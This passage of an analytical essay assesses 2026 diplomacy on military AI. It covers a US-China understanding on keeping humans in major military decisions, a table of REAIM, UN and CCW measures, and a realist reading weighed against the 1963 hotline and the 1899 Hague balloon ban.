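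In February of that year, the Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic forbid lethal autonomous warfare in its contract. This is consistent with the November understanding if the understanding only requires a human to start each major operation. If it requires more, Washington promised a rival something it had refused an American supplier. A realist could accept that if China made the same promise, but China has not publicly done so.

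Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the dialogue due that month, and Bessent's reported remarks give no results from it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce, and mentions no plan for an AI agreement.

### The record in one table

None of these measures restricts what a state may build or possess. A binding CCW protocol might, if it banned the development of some weapons, but the proposals focused mainly on how armies use them.

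| Measure | Binding? | Kind of limit | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | No | Use, in general terms | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | No | Use | Endorsed | Declined | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | No | Use | Accepted | Accepted | Not a party |
| REAIM principles, February 2026 | No | Use | Declined | Declined | Did not endorse |
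| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | None | Accepted | Accepted | Not a party |
| UN committee's call for treaty talks, October 2026 | No | None yet | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | No | Use | Accepted, according to Bessent | Not confirmed | Not a party |
| Mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol, November 2026 | The protocol would bind its parties | Mainly use | Opposed | No public commitment | Refused |
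| Mandate to elaborate an instrument, November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The great powers have mainly accepted limits that were general or that covered decisions leaders would want to keep for themselves anyway. It is harder to tell from these talks whether they would accept a limit on capabilities, because nobody formally proposed one to them. Their refusals are better evidence about limits on use, which should be easier to accept than limits on capabilities.

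### The realist reading and the reply

This record is almost exactly what a realist would expect. No great power is bound by any new rule on military AI, and none has given up a capability. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those rented abroad. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between this and the understanding on human involvement.

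He was right that the two are compatible, but only because such a promise does not limit the race, which is the subject of Cremona's argument.

The events in Geneva are hard to reconcile with part of the realist case. Russia and the United States could have allowed negotiations, blocked the result later under the consensus rule, and refused to join any protocol that emerged. If rules without force have no effect, neither had much reason to spend a week arguing over one verb. They evidently thought the word mattered. Negotiations might have raised expectations, put pressure on their allies, or made a weapon disreputable even for states outside the treaty. This suggests that great powers take law seriously enough to resist it early, which makes agreement harder but contradicts the view that law has no effect on them.

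Those who hope for a treaty can reply that nuclear arms control also began with talk. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which limited no weapons. Both were adding missiles quickly, and an observer that July could have reached much the same verdict on nuclear arms that realists now reach on AI. But in August the two countries signed a binding ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and nine years later they signed their first limits on missiles.

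The comparison has two weaknesses. The United States and the Soviet Union had just come close to nuclear war, and no AI incident has frightened Washington and Beijing as much. The two superpowers had also been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and each could detect the other's explosions in the atmosphere without inspectors. Beijing would have no comparable way to check whether an American officer had approved a strike.

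Early steps also often lead nowhere, and people remember those less. In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When other governments renewed the ban in 1907, France and Germany stayed out because aircraft had begun to look useful. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya. Autonomous weapons are further along than aircraft were in 1907, since armies are already using AI in war while diplomats discuss it. The balloon ban is therefore a closer parallel than the hotline.
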